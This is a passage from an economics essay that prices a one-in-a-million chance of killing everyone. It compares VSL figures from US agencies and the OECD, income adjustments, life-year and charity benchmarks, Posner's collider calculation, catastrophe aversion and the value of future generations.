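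In the extreme case, people would offer $100 whatever the size of the risk reduction. Dividing $100 by a reduction of 1 in 10,000 gives a VSL of $1 million, while dividing by 1 in 100,000 gives $10 million. At one in a million, the VSL is $100 million, and the expected cost in the base case rises to $800 billion. The researcher's choice of which risk reduction to ask about would then determine the VSL.

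Economists therefore test surveys by varying the risk reduction, either for the same respondents or between groups, and checking whether the amounts people say they would pay change. *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists three marks of a good survey: such a test, a clear statement of the baseline risk, and visual aids.

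Most economists blame the failures on respondents' trouble with small numbers. But people may in fact not value safety in proportion to the risk, in which case the formula describes them badly and there is no single VSL to multiply by 8 billion. The US Department of Transportation assumes proportionality for small risks. Wage studies can do little to test that assumption at the scale of the base case, because an average American job carries a risk of death of three or four in 100,000 a year, nearly 3,000 times the base case's 1 in 80 million. The $10 per person is therefore extrapolated from much larger risks, and the case for it is mostly theoretical.

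Combining the two kinds of evidence gives somewhat lower values than the US wage studies alone. OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* collected more than 4,000 estimates from 277 studies in 49 countries, and used about 2,400 of the newer ones to set its recommended values. The averages are between $7.1 million and $8.5 million for OECD members and high-income countries, and far lower for poorer countries. Apart from cancer, the type of risk made no significant difference to the values. The risks studied included house fires, nuclear accidents and military risks, but not human extinction.

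### How US agencies reach their numbers

In 2013 the Department of Transportation recalculated its VSL using only recent wage studies based on the full count of deaths at work, as five economists had advised. It found 15 such studies and excluded six. Three had no figure for workers in general, and one measured differences in risk only by occupation. The other two produced values of $21.7 million and $36.2 million in 2012 dollars, which the department considered implausibly high. The values from the remaining nine ranged from $7.2 million to $12.8 million and averaged $9.14 million.

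If the department had kept the two high estimates, the average would have been $12.7 million. The nine studies are also less independent than their number suggests. All of them use the same data on deaths, and W. Kip Viscusi, who sat on the advisory panel, wrote or co-wrote six. (He also co-wrote or wrote both of the high estimates that the department rejected.)

To keep the value current, the department multiplies it by the growth in prices and in real income:

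VSL now = VSL then × (prices now / prices then) × (real income now / real income then)^ε

The exponent ε is the income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1 per cent. The department had used 0.55 in 2011. Newer studies gave overall estimates of about 1.3 to 1.6, and theory also suggested a figure above 1. But these studies compared richer and poorer workers at one time, and the department was not sure that the same elasticity would hold as a whole population grew richer, so it chose 1. From 2012 to 2015, prices rose by 3.23 per cent and real earnings by 1.79 per cent, which raised the VSL from $9.14 million to $9.6 million.

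The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with later updates, lists values of $9.1 million for 2012, $10.2 million for 2017, $11.8 million for 2021 and $14.2 million for 2025. Most of the increase is inflation, and the values are still based on the same nine studies. By this measure, the $10 million that people still quote as the federal figure is almost a decade out of date.

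The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reaches nearly the same value from a different literature review. It starts from $9.0 million in 2013 and now uses $14.1 million, with a low value of $6.6 million and a high value of $21.5 million (Kearsley, 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*).

EPA bases its value on older research, 21 wage studies and five surveys that EPA (2016) dates to between 1974 and 1991. It recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, regardless of age or income. EPA (2016) puts the equivalent for 2013 at $9.7 million after adjusting for inflation and income growth. Inflation since then would bring that to a little over $13 million. The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026) gives a lower figure of about $11.7 million, which is close to the 2006 value adjusted for inflation alone.

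| Value of a statistical life | Origin | Expected cost in the base case |
|---|---|---|
| $6.6 million | US health rules, low | $53 billion |
| $7.1–8.5 million | Averages for OECD and high-income countries | $57–68 billion |
| $10 million | Base case | $80 billion |
| $14.1 million | US health rules, central | $113 billion |
| $14.2 million | US transport rules | $114 billion |
| $21.5 million | US health rules, high | $172 billion |

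The $10 million figure is below all the current central values of these US agencies but well within the range of the evidence. The highest and lowest values in the table differ by a factor of just over three, which is small compared with the disagreements over the probability. The Department of Transportation says it can't estimate how likely the true value is to fall within a given range, and it tells officials not to treat its VSL as a line between justified and unjustified spending.

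Rising incomes matter more over a lifetime. Kearsley projects that real earnings, and with them the VSL, will grow by 1.117 per cent a year in the long run. If a $10 million VSL grew at that rate for 80 years, the present value of the base case at a 2 per cent discount rate would be about $57 billion, compared with $40 billion if the VSL stayed constant. At 3 per cent, it would be $41 billion instead of $30 billion.

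### Changes in 2026

In January 2026 EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine-particle pollution. Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) dates the announcement to 12 January, when the agency released its analysis of a rule for combustion turbines. E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* reports that EPA had estimated long-term health benefits of up to $670 million for the 2024 version of the rule. The final analysis had no such estimate. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reported an email that extended the new wording to all new clean-air rules.

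EPA argued that its earlier estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision" because it had published single figures for effects it did not understand that well. It said the effects had become more uncertain as pollution fell, and questioned whether to count benefits in places where the air already meets national standards. It also objected that most of the benefits of many rules came from cutting fine particles and ozone, when the rules were meant to control something else. The agency will keep estimating changes in emissions, and says it will return to money values once it trusts the modelling.

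Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* disputes each of these reasons. EPA has published ranges and probability distributions along with its central estimates for decades, and expert panels have repeatedly approved its methods. Scientific reviews support a link between fine particles and death even below the national standard, which is a policy decision and not a level at which the harm stops. The report also argues that a benefit counts whether or not officials intended it. The 55-mile-an-hour speed limit of 1974, for example, was meant to save fuel but also prevented road deaths. EPA still puts money values on industry's costs, although these are uncertain too, and its turbine analysis spent six lines on that uncertainty. Putting a money value on only the costs favours weaker rules.

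The legal effect is smaller than the reaction suggested. *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (Arnold & Porter, 2026; also carried by Mondaq, 2026) explains that the Clean Air Act largely tells EPA to set limits without weighing industry's costs against the money value of better health. The practice of comparing them comes from presidential orders. EPA has not abandoned the VSL either, and its web page still recommended the $7.4 million default after an update on 26 January.

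EPA objects mainly to the estimated number of deaths, not to the value of preventing one. If decades of research on air pollution leave too much uncertainty for a money value, then the base case is certainly too uncertain, because its probability rests on judgment about an event with no precedent. Resources for the Future's answer is to state the range and show how the result varies across it. The same could be done for catastrophes, though the range would be much wider.

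In February, the Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew its 2024 guidance on valuing children's lives and returned to one VSL for all ages (Federal Register, 2026). The guidance had set the VSL of people under 18 at $26 million, twice the adult value, for testing how much a result depended on its assumptions. The commission said that the evidence came from only four surveys, some of unrepresentative groups such as parents in Milan and Orlando, and that no other agency did the same. It also saw no reason for a person's VSL to halve at 18. It said that doubling the value for the young could look like an attempt to inflate the benefits of rules it favoured, and could expose those rules to challenge in court.

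The age rule makes a moderate difference for a risk to everyone. About 2.4 billion people are under 18, and counting each of them at $20 million would add $24 billion to the base case, for an expected cost of $104 billion.

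## Choosing one value for eight billion people

The $10 million figure reflects what Americans would pay for safety, but only about 4 per cent of the 8 billion people in the base case are American. Most of the others are much poorer. According to Our World in Data, the World Bank's upper limit for a low-income country in 2025 was a national income of $1,175 per head. The base case's $10 per person is about three days' income for someone at that limit and about one hour's income for an average American, counting every hour of the year.

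### Adjusting for income

Few poor countries have good studies of their own, so economists usually take a rich country's value and scale it by income:

**V = V_US × (income / US income)^ε**

V is the other country's VSL, and ε is the income elasticity, which US agencies also use to update their own VSLs. If ε is 1, people everywhere would pay the same share of their income for the same reduction in risk. If ε is above 1, poorer people would pay a smaller share, because food and rent take up more of their income.

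Viscusi and Masterman, in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, analysed 953 estimates from 68 wage studies. They found an income elasticity of the VSL of 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just above 1 elsewhere. Starting from $9.6 million for the United States, they used an elasticity of 1 to calculate average values of $107,000 for low-income countries, $420,000 for lower-middle-income, $1.2 million for upper-middle-income and $6.4 million for high-income. They preferred this method to using foreign wage studies directly. The foreign studies in their sample had a higher average VSL than the American ones ($15.6 million against $13.0 million), even though the workers earned less. They attribute this to publication bias, as foreign researchers tend to use American values to judge what is plausible.

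Survey evidence points to similar elasticities. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, found about 0.55 for affluent countries and 1 for poorer ones. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe recommend 1.5 for transfers to poorer countries. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* uses 1 as the default, with recommended tests at 0.5 for rich countries and 1.5 for the rest. For Tanzania, raising the elasticity from 1 to 1.5 lowers the VSL from about $240,000 to $127,000.

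For the world as a whole, the figures in StatisticsTimes' *List of Countries by Projected GDP per capita* imply an average of about $14,600 per head in 2025. Inflate Your Mind's *Per Capita GDP* gives $89,271 for the United States. The world average is therefore about 16.3 per cent of the American one, and at an elasticity of 1:

$10 million × 0.163 = $1.63 million per death

$1.63 million × 8,000 expected deaths ≈ $13 billion

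Starting from the $14.2 million in current US transport rules would give about $19 billion.

For elasticities other than 1, putting the world's average income into the formula gives the wrong answer, because the average of countries' VSLs differs from the VSL at the average income. A rough alternative is to use Viscusi and Masterman's four income groups, which have about 0.7, 3.1, 2.8 and 1.4 billion people, from poorest to richest. With an American VSL of $10 million, the base case comes to about $29 billion at an elasticity of 0.5, $14 billion at 1 and $9 billion at 1.5. At an elasticity of 1, the high-income countries account for about two-thirds of the total cost but less than a fifth of the deaths.

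The total also depends on how one converts foreign incomes into dollars. Many goods are cheaper in poor countries, so market exchange rates understate how well people there live. Adjusted for prices, the world average income is about $25,900 in the StatisticsTimes figures, or 29 per cent of the American level, which raises the base case from $13 billion to $23 billion. At an elasticity of 1, both totals represent the same payments, since everyone gives up about 0.011 per cent of a year's income either way. Those payments would contribute $13 billion to a project priced in dollars, but the payers would give up goods and services worth $23 billion at American prices.

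Published world averages imply similar or somewhat higher totals. The OECD derives an average of $2.7 million from its worldwide collection of studies, which implies $22 billion for the base case. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) calculates an average of $3.76 million for the World Health Organization's member states in 2024, adjusted for prices, which implies $30 billion. It projects that economic growth will raise this average to $9.77 million by 2100, almost the American figure used here. If the value grows at a steady rate until then, a risk spread over 80 years costs about $50 billion before discounting.

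### Whether a poor person's death should count for less

Viscusi and Masterman's values for individual countries range from $45,000 in Burundi to $18.3 million in Bermuda, so one death in Bermuda counts as much as about 400 in Burundi. Anyone who thinks that all lives matter equally will object that being poor doesn't make a person's death less bad. US agencies already apply one VSL to rich and poor Americans, although the formula would give them different values.

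OECD accepts that a single value may suit a formal group of countries such as the European Union, where each country typically has one vote. It also says analysts could consider one value across countries for air pollution and climate change. The case for one value is at least as strong for a global catastrophe. But OECD's default is a separate value for each country, which is also the most common practice in studies of climate change.

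The argument for letting the VSL vary with income is that it is meant to measure what people would choose to give up. At an elasticity of 1, someone with an income of $1,175 would pay about 13 cents to remove a one-in-a-million risk. If that person's government spent $10 per person, the American value, it would be taking money from things its citizens want more. The American value becomes unaffordable for larger risks. Removing a 1-in-10,000 risk would cost $1,000 per person, which is most of a year's income. On this view, using a lower value respects poor people's priorities and is not a judgment of their worth.

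The right value depends largely on who pays for the research. If American taxpayers fund it, people in Burundi give up nothing, and their inability to pay is a weak reason to count their deaths for less. A defender of income-based values can reply that people in Burundi would still rather have the $10 in cash. They probably would, but a research agency rarely chooses between funding a grant and handing out cash in Burundi.

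Income-based values are most troubling when they steer protection towards the rich, for example by making it look cheaper to put a dangerous factory in a poor country. That can't happen with a catastrophe that kills everyone or no one, because research that protects people in rich countries also protects people in poor ones. The choice of values still affects how much to spend.

### Distributional weights

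Economists can respect what people would pay and still count their deaths equally. An extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, and a distributional weight adjusts each person's gains and losses for this:

**weight = (US income / person's income)^η**

The exponent η (eta) measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. If η is 1, a dollar counts twice as much for someone with half the income. Multiplying the income-based VSL by the weight gives:

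weighted VSL = V_US × (income / US income)^ε × (US income / income)^η

When η equals ε, the two income terms cancel and everyone's weighted VSL is $10 million. The base case then returns to $80 billion.

The same weights have to apply to the costs. With both exponents equal to 1, the earlier $20 million project that removes a thousandth of the lifetime risk has a weighted benefit of $80 million. If average Americans pay for it, their weight is 1, so the cost stays at $20 million and the project is worthwhile. If people with incomes of $1,175 pay, their weight is 76, so the cost counts as about $1.5 billion, far more than the benefit. Without weights, the income-adjusted benefit is only $13 million, so the project is not worthwhile even if Americans pay.

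Using world average income instead of American income as the reference point for the weights would shrink the $80 million benefit and the $20 million cost to Americans by the same proportion, so the benefit would still be four times the cost. The $80 billion total is therefore in dollars as an average American values them, and it makes sense to compare it with costs that Americans bear.

One problem with weights is that they make poor people's deaths count for more than rich people's if η is larger than ε. With η at 2 and ε at 1, the death of someone with half the average American income would count as $20 million. The OECD leaves weights out of its recommendations because it finds no agreement on their rationale, their usefulness or how to apply them. Pega and colleagues instead want analysts to report separately how the benefits and costs fall on different groups.

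### Counting years of life

With a single VSL, the death of a 90-year-old also counts as much as the death of a child. Some analysts therefore divide the VSL by the years an average adult has left and multiply the result by the years each victim loses. If the average American adult has 40 years left, a VSL of $10 million implies $250,000 per life-year. The death of someone with 10 years left then counts as $2.5 million, and the death of a child with 75 years left as almost $19 million.

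This matters a great deal for a disease that mainly kills the old, but much less when everyone is at risk, because the high values for children and the low values for old people largely offset each other. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimated how many years the people alive then would lose if everyone died at once. He subtracted a mean age of 38 from a life expectancy of 70.5 and got 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years for 7.6 billion people. With 8 billion people the loss is 260 billion years, so a one-in-a-million chance of it is an expected loss of 260,000 life-years. At $250,000 per life-year, that comes to $65 billion.

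Lewis calls his method very naive, and it probably gives too low a figure. Someone who has reached 38 has already survived the risk of dying younger, so they can expect to live past 70.5. If people worldwide have 40 years left on average, like the American adults in the example, the total is $80 billion again. The method also assumes that every year of life has the same value, which little evidence supports. The OECD advises against adjusting for age at all.

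Health economists value life-years differently. ECO-CHICA (2026), a project on the health effects of climate policy, contrasts finance and environment ministries, which use the VSL, with health systems on fixed budgets. Health systems usually count years of life adjusted for illness, and compare the cost of gaining one with what the same money would achieve elsewhere in the budget. A commenter on Lewis's post quotes a study of biological risks that treats anything under $100,000 per adjusted life-year as a reasonable purchase in a rich country. At that price, without the adjustment for illness, the base case comes to $26 billion. The lower price per year reduces the total far more than the switch from deaths to years.

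### What else the money could buy

A comparison with the VSL assumes that people would otherwise spend the money on themselves. A donor may have a much better alternative. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) puts the average cost of saving a life at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for payments that encourage childhood vaccination and $5,500 for mosquito nets. At roughly $5,000 per life, saving 8,000 lives costs $40 million.

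A donor who can save a life for $5,000, and who cares only about the number of people saved, shouldn't pay more than $40 million to remove the entire risk in the base case. That is one two-thousandth of $80 billion. Spread over 80 years, it is $500,000 a year, enough for a handful of researchers. The $5,000 is an opportunity cost, what it would take to save someone else, and doesn't measure what a life is worth.

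In October 2025, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do the most good with their time and money, Impatient_Longtermist (2025) summarised Charles Jones's paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* in a post titled *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude). Impatient_Longtermist used the paper's value of $10 million per American life to argue that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much on AI safety as the whole world did in 2024. A commenter, Midtermist12, objected that charities recommended by GiveWell save lives for about $5,000 each, roughly 2,000 times less, so the same money would save far more people, and with near certainty. Midtermist12 still thought there were strong arguments for AI safety, including the value of future generations and the possibility that global health would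 run short of cheap opportunities.

Impatient_Longtermist agreed completely, but thought Jones was not trying to rank AI safety against every other way of doing good. By using the government's standard value, counting only Americans and looking only 20 years ahead, Jones had put the problem in a form that officials already use.

The reply is a fair account of why the $10 million appears in such arguments, but the objection is weaker than it implies. The $10 million is the most a government would pay to save a life, whereas the $5,000 is what saving one costs. AI safety would be 2,000 times worse than GiveWell's charities only if it cost $10 million per life saved. The objection is stronger against very large budgets, because a government that keeps spending until the last dollar is barely worthwhile will pay about $10 million for the last life it saves.

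Lewis considered a $1 billion project that cuts the year's 1-in-10,000 risk of extinction by one per cent, or one in a million. That saves 7,600 lives on average, at about $130,000 each, which is far below the VSL but about 26 times the cost per life saved by GiveWell's charities. Lewis also estimated the cost per life-year. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, he got a mean of $9,200, which he thought compared badly with the best global health programmes but well with extra healthcare spending in rich countries.

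A commenter on his post assumed a 1-in-10 chance that AI kills everyone within 50 years, and that $1 billion of research would remove a hundredth of that risk. The research would then cost $125 per life saved, far less than saving someone with mosquito nets. Work on AI can therefore meet the charity benchmark, but here the money has to remove a thousand times as much risk as in Lewis's example.

Cheap ways to save lives are also limited. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year according to GiveWell, so even if charities could prevent every death for $5,000, they could use only $3 billion a year. The benchmark therefore suits a donor with a few million dollars better than a government considering tens of billions. But malaria mostly kills young children, who have more years to lose than the average person. If each child saved gains 60 years, GiveWell's charities provide a life-year for about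 $83. At that price, the base case's 260,000 life-years are worth only $22 million.

Government spending on catastrophes suggests a value between these extremes. According to Gans, in *i think we will be ok*, the economist Judith Chevalier used spending on asteroid risks to suggest a value of about $750,000 per life. That would make the base case worth $6 billion. But governments may spend too little on asteroids, in which case using this value would lead to too little spending on other catastrophes as well.

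### Which total suits which decision

| Way of valuing the deaths | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| American value for everyone | 8,000 deaths × $10 million | $80 billion |
| Life-years at a value derived from the VSL | 260,000 years × $250,000 | $65 billion |
| Life-years at a rich health system's price | 260,000 years × $100,000 | $26 billion |
| Income-adjusted, with incomes corrected for prices | 8,000 deaths × $2.9 million | $23 billion |
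| Income-adjusted, at market exchange rates | 8,000 deaths × $1.63 million | $13 billion |
| American citizens only | 330 deaths × $10 million | $3.3 billion |
| Charity benchmark | 8,000 deaths × $5,000 | $40 million |

A US agency that must justify spending by its benefits to Americans has reason to use $3.3 billion, which is already a quarter of the $13 billion income-adjusted world total at market exchange rates. The $80 billion figure suits a rich country that pays for the work itself and counts foreigners equally with its own citizens. If many countries share the bill according to what their own citizens would pay, the $13 billion is a better guide to how much they could raise.

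A health ministry with a fixed budget should value life-years at the price it uses for its other programmes, and would normally count only its own population. A donor who can give anywhere should start from the charity benchmark, and needs a further reason, such as concern for future generations, to pay more.

OHE's *Two numbers, one decision*, on the health costs of climate change, calls the VSL "powerful for visibility, contested for allocation". That also applies to the $80 billion, which helps to show officials the size of the problem, but a research council can't use it to choose which projects to fund. If the council's money has to go to research, it can't buy mosquito nets, so its opportunity cost is the best other research it could support.

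## Adding small risks across a whole population

World output is about $117 trillion a year, at an average income of $14,600 a head, so the base case's $80 billion is about 0.07 per cent of it. At a risk of 1 per cent, the same VSL implies that avoiding the risk is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American's annual income of about $89,000. If death were certain, the figure would be $10 million each and $80 quadrillion in total, nearly 700 times annual world output. Humanity couldn't pay that to survive, so the $80 quadrillion makes sense only as a step in a calculation that multiplies it by a small probability.

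Payments stop rising in proportion to risk because people run out of money. The woman in the earlier example has lifetime wealth w of $2 million, values staying alive at ln(w / $13,500), and puts no value on money after her death. The most she would pay to remove a risk p is the amount x at which she no longer cares whether she pays or keeps the risk:

ln((w − x) / $13,500) = (1 − p) × ln(w / $13,500)

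The least she would accept for taking on the same risk is the amount y that satisfies:

(1 − p) × ln((w + y) / $13,500) = ln(w / $13,500)

| Risk of death | Risk × $10 million | Most she would pay to remove it | Least she would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $9,970 | $10,030 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $97,500 | $104,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1 million | $787,000 | $1.49 million |
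| 1 in 2 | $5 million | $1.84 million | $294 million |
| Certain | $10 million | $1.99 million | No amount |

For risks up to about 1 in 1,000, the three amounts are nearly the same. At 1 in 100 they still differ by only a few per cent, although someone who had to pay out of one year's income could not afford them. For larger risks the amounts diverge quickly, and a single value per life no longer describes her choices.

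Multiplying by the population is therefore valid when the risk to each person is small and the resulting total is small compared with everyone's combined resources. A one-in-a-million risk meets both conditions, but a 10 per cent risk of extinction meets neither. Pricing the extinction risk at $10 million a life would give $8 quadrillion, far more than people could pay to remove it.

### Posner's accelerator calculation

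Posner's rule of dividing the value of a life by 100 assumes that proportionality also fails for very small risks. For the Brookhaven collider, the rule reduced a value of about $5 million, based on wage studies, to $50,000. He then doubled the loss as a "crude adjustment" for future lives:

$50,000 × 6 billion people = $300 trillion

$300 trillion × 2 = $600 trillion

At Posner's probability of 1 in 10 million a year, this gave the $60 million annual cost that turned the collider's net benefit into a loss. The other inputs were rough too. According to Parson, Posner chose his probability by interpolating between the two safety teams' limits. He used an early draft of the Brookhaven review, which had a middle estimate of 1 in 5 million a year that the team later revised to 1 in 500,000. Posner said he had "plucked" the collider's benefit of $250 million a year out of the air, and considered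 it a gross exaggeration.

The Harvard Crimson defended valuing a life less when the risk is small, calling the idea intuitive. Most people would want a great deal of money, perhaps billions of dollars, to play a round of Russian roulette. But at some point they won't pay more for a slightly better safety belt. Posner expected them to ignore a small enough risk and ask nothing for bearing it.

A constant value of a statistical life (VSL) already explains the safety belt example. If a better belt removes a risk of 1 in 10 million, it is worth $1 to someone with a VSL of $10 million, so refusing to pay $5 for it is consistent with that VSL. Posner claims that the buyer would pay only about one cent. The Russian roulette example doesn't support this claim either. The woman in it would demand more than a proportional amount to play, but the difference disappears well before the risk falls to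 one in a million. Parson adds evidence that people tend to ignore small risks but overestimate those that are unknown, uncontrollable or dreaded. The risk from a machine that might destroy the Earth seems to be all three.

The cut also produces odd rankings, in which some smaller catastrophes cost more than extinction. Posner considered an asteroid 2 km across that would kill 1.5 billion people, with a probability of about 1 in 250,000 a year. That probability was above his threshold, so he used $2 million per life and got a loss of $3 quadrillion. His estimate for the death of a quarter of humanity was five times his estimate for the death of everyone, even after he doubled the extinction figure to account for future lives. In the talk that Reason reported, killing 100 million Americans also cost more than extinction.

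In a New York Times review of *Catastrophe*, the philosopher Peter Singer called Posner's argument for the reduced value "bizarre." In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *Apocalypse When?* (2005), he avoids the problem by counting lives. A probability of 1 in 5 million a year, multiplied by 6 billion people, gives an expected loss of 1,200 lives a year. Those lives are worth $60 million at Posner's reduced value and $6 billion at $5 million each.

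Eric Johnson, the law professor who wrote *The Black Hole Case*, replied that "dead is dead". Suppose a peach has a one-in-a-billion chance of carrying a lethal strain of bacteria. The peach either carries it or doesn't, and the probability only measures what the eater doesn't know. Someone who dies from eating it is as dead as if the odds had been one in three. If people demand disproportionately little compensation for small risks, Johnson thinks they are being irrational and cost-benefit analysis should protect decisions from that irrationality instead of copying it.

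Johnson also showed how easily the result changes. If the benefits are $350 million a year and each life is valued at $35,000, the collider has a net benefit of $1.1 billion. He seems to have left out Posner's doubling, but including it still leaves about $950 million. At Posner's probability, Johnson's own figure of $30 quadrillion for the loss gives an expected loss of $3 billion a year, or about $26 billion in present value over ten years, which is more than ten times the benefits Posner assumed.

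Johnson next tried to count future lives properly. At $129,000 for each year of life, 6 billion people living on Earth for another 5 billion years are worth $3.87 × 10^24. But American injury law generally awards nothing for death itself, only for the suffering before it and the losses of surviving relatives, so if everyone died instantly, the damages might be zero. Johnson concluded that cost-benefit analysis is little help in deciding the case, and proposed that judges consider human factors instead, such as group pressure among the scientists and how long theories in their field have lasted.

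That conclusion is stronger than his examples justify. Most of the range from zero to 10^24 comes from decisions about whose losses count, and an analyst can state those decisions openly.

### Independent and common risks

Two very different situations can have the same expected cost. In one, each of 8 billion people has an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying, for example from a rare reaction to a common medicine, and the number of deaths will almost certainly be between 7,600 and 8,400. In the other, there is a one-in-a-million chance that a single event kills everyone. Each person faces the same risk in both situations and would pay the same $10 to remove it, so the expected cost is $80 billion either way.

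Suppose, however, that a government counts the harm from D deaths as D^a. The common risk then counts 10^(6(a − 1)) times as much as the independent risks. If a is 1, the two count equally. If a is 1.1, the common risk counts four times as much, or $320 billion. If a is 0.9, it counts a quarter as much, or $20 billion. A slight departure from counting deaths equally has a large effect when the number of deaths can differ by a factor of a million.

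Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, call one distribution of deaths more catastrophic than another if it has the same average but is more spread out. Someone is catastrophe-averse if they prefer the less spread-out distribution and catastrophe-accepting if they prefer the more spread-out one. They point out that economic models of climate catastrophe usually assume catastrophe aversion, because they treat society as one person who dislikes large losses of consumption.

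The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses three environmental problems to argue for aversion to catastrophe. One creates a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people will die, another a 50 per cent chance that 400 will die, and the last is certain to kill 200. Each has an expected toll of 200, but Sunstein would deal with the first before the others. He thinks that losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population at the time, would do more than a million times as much social harm as losing 200. For a similar reason, the American president and vice president don't fly together. Travelling separately makes it more likely that at least one of them dies in a crash, but much less likely that the country loses both.

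Schelling used another flight example to argue the opposite. A family of four must choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective, and nobody knows which. If they each take a different aircraft, one of them dies and three are left to grieve. If they travel together, they have a one-in-four chance of all dying, and otherwise they all survive. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, and Schelling thought society should encourage them to fly together.

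A concern for fairness can also lead a government to accept catastrophes. In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that a preference for sharing risk equally conflicts with an aversion to catastrophe, if a government judges outcomes only by the number of deaths. Suppose one person faces a 20 per cent risk of death and another faces none. The government could instead give each an independent risk of 10 per cent. The expected number of deaths stays at 0.2, but there is now an 18 per cent chance that exactly one person dies and a 1 per cent chance that both do. If two deaths are k times as bad as one, the expected harm changes from 0.2 to 0.18 + 0.01k. Equal sharing is better only if k is below 2, which means that two deaths are less than twice as bad as one. A government with that preference would also choose a 10 per cent risk of a single event that kills both people over two independent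 10 per cent risks.

Keeney's result doesn't apply to someone who values equal chances in themselves and also cares about the number of deaths. Such a person can want risks to be shared equally and still think a catastrophe is worse than scattered deaths. This kind of fairness also gives no reason to prefer one version of the base case to the other, because everyone faces a one-in-a-million risk in both.

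Surveys mostly find catastrophe acceptance. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 survey results, of which 13 show acceptance, three show aversion and three are mixed. In one set of questions, involving up to 100,000 deaths, at least 70 per cent of respondents preferred a gamble to a fixed number of deaths. But the wording of the question strongly affects the answers. In a 1981 study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, respondents chose between programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the researchers described the results as deaths, 78 per cent preferred the gamble, but when they described the same results as lives saved, 72 per cent preferred the certain option.

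The choices were hypothetical and most involved fewer than 1,000 people, so they are weak evidence about a risk to all 8 billion. If everyone died, nobody would be left to grieve, but society also couldn't recover.

Governments may neglect common risks, however much weight those risks deserve. In *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones*, Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt (2017) argue that society usually takes more care to prevent deaths whose number officials can forecast fairly accurately than deaths whose number they can't, even when the expected number is the same. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt then worked, attributed this partly to the difficulty of estimating low probabilities and partly to decision-makers' incentives. Officials who ignored the independent risks would see about 8,000 deaths, while those who ignored the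 common risk would almost certainly see none and could believe they had been right.

### Future generations

A risk that one event will kill everyone also threatens all later generations. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of people with one that kills everyone. If each had a probability of one in a million, the expected death tolls would be 7,920 and 8,000, a difference of only 1 per cent. Parfit thought the second war far worse, because civilisation could probably recover from the first.

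Estimates of how many future lives a catastrophe would prevent can be enormous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years, or about 10^16 future lives. He concluded that lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one-millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. By the same method, removing a one-in-a-million risk would be worth 10 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive.

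In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) objects that Bostrom's risk reduction is much larger than it sounds, because it has to improve the chance of surviving the entire billion years, not just this century. For that chance to be even 1 in 100 million, the total risk of extinction would have to stay below about 2 in a million in every century. Many people who make such arguments put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent, and nobody alive today has much control over the risk a million years from now.

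Preventing one catastrophe is also worth less if another is likely to follow. If the extinction risk is r in every century, humanity can expect to survive for about 1/r centuries after avoiding a catastrophe now. The table gives the resulting estimates of future lives at stake in the base case, with a population of 8 billion and about 100 million births a year.

| Extinction risk per century | Expected length of the future | Future lives | Expected loss from a one-in-a-million risk |
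|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 years | 50 billion | 50,000 lives |
| 1% | 10,000 years | 1 trillion | 1 million lives |
| 0.01% | 1 million years | 100 trillion | 100 million lives |
| None for a billion years | 1 billion years | 10^17 | 100 billion lives |

Thorstad applies this correction to a published estimate for biological risks, in which $250 billion of spending lowers the risk by 1 per cent. Under one of the estimate's three methods for calculating how often biological catastrophes occur, saving a year of life costs $18 to $50. If the total extinction risk is 20 per cent a century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending lowers biological risk only in the present century, the cost rises again, to between $35,000 and $100,000. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health programmes is about $100.

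These results make it harder to hold two common beliefs together, that extinction is likely and that preventing it has astronomical value. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad shows that if every century is equally valuable and equally risky, removing a given fraction of this century's risk is worth that fraction of one century's value, however high the risk is. He thinks the only good way to keep both beliefs is to suppose that humanity is in a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall permanently to a very low level, and he considers that unlikely.

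But an unlikely possibility can account for most of the average. Suppose the risk has a 90 per cent chance of staying at 20 per cent a century and a 10 per cent chance of soon falling to 0.01 per cent. The second possibility then contributes up to 10 million expected lives, far more than the first. Thorstad's argument shows that the value of the future depends heavily on later risks, but not that the value is small. Even at 20 per cent a century, the future lives at stake are about six times the 8,000 expected deaths in the base case. For people who think that failing to create a life harms nobody, the figure remains 8,000.

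### Several catastrophes at once

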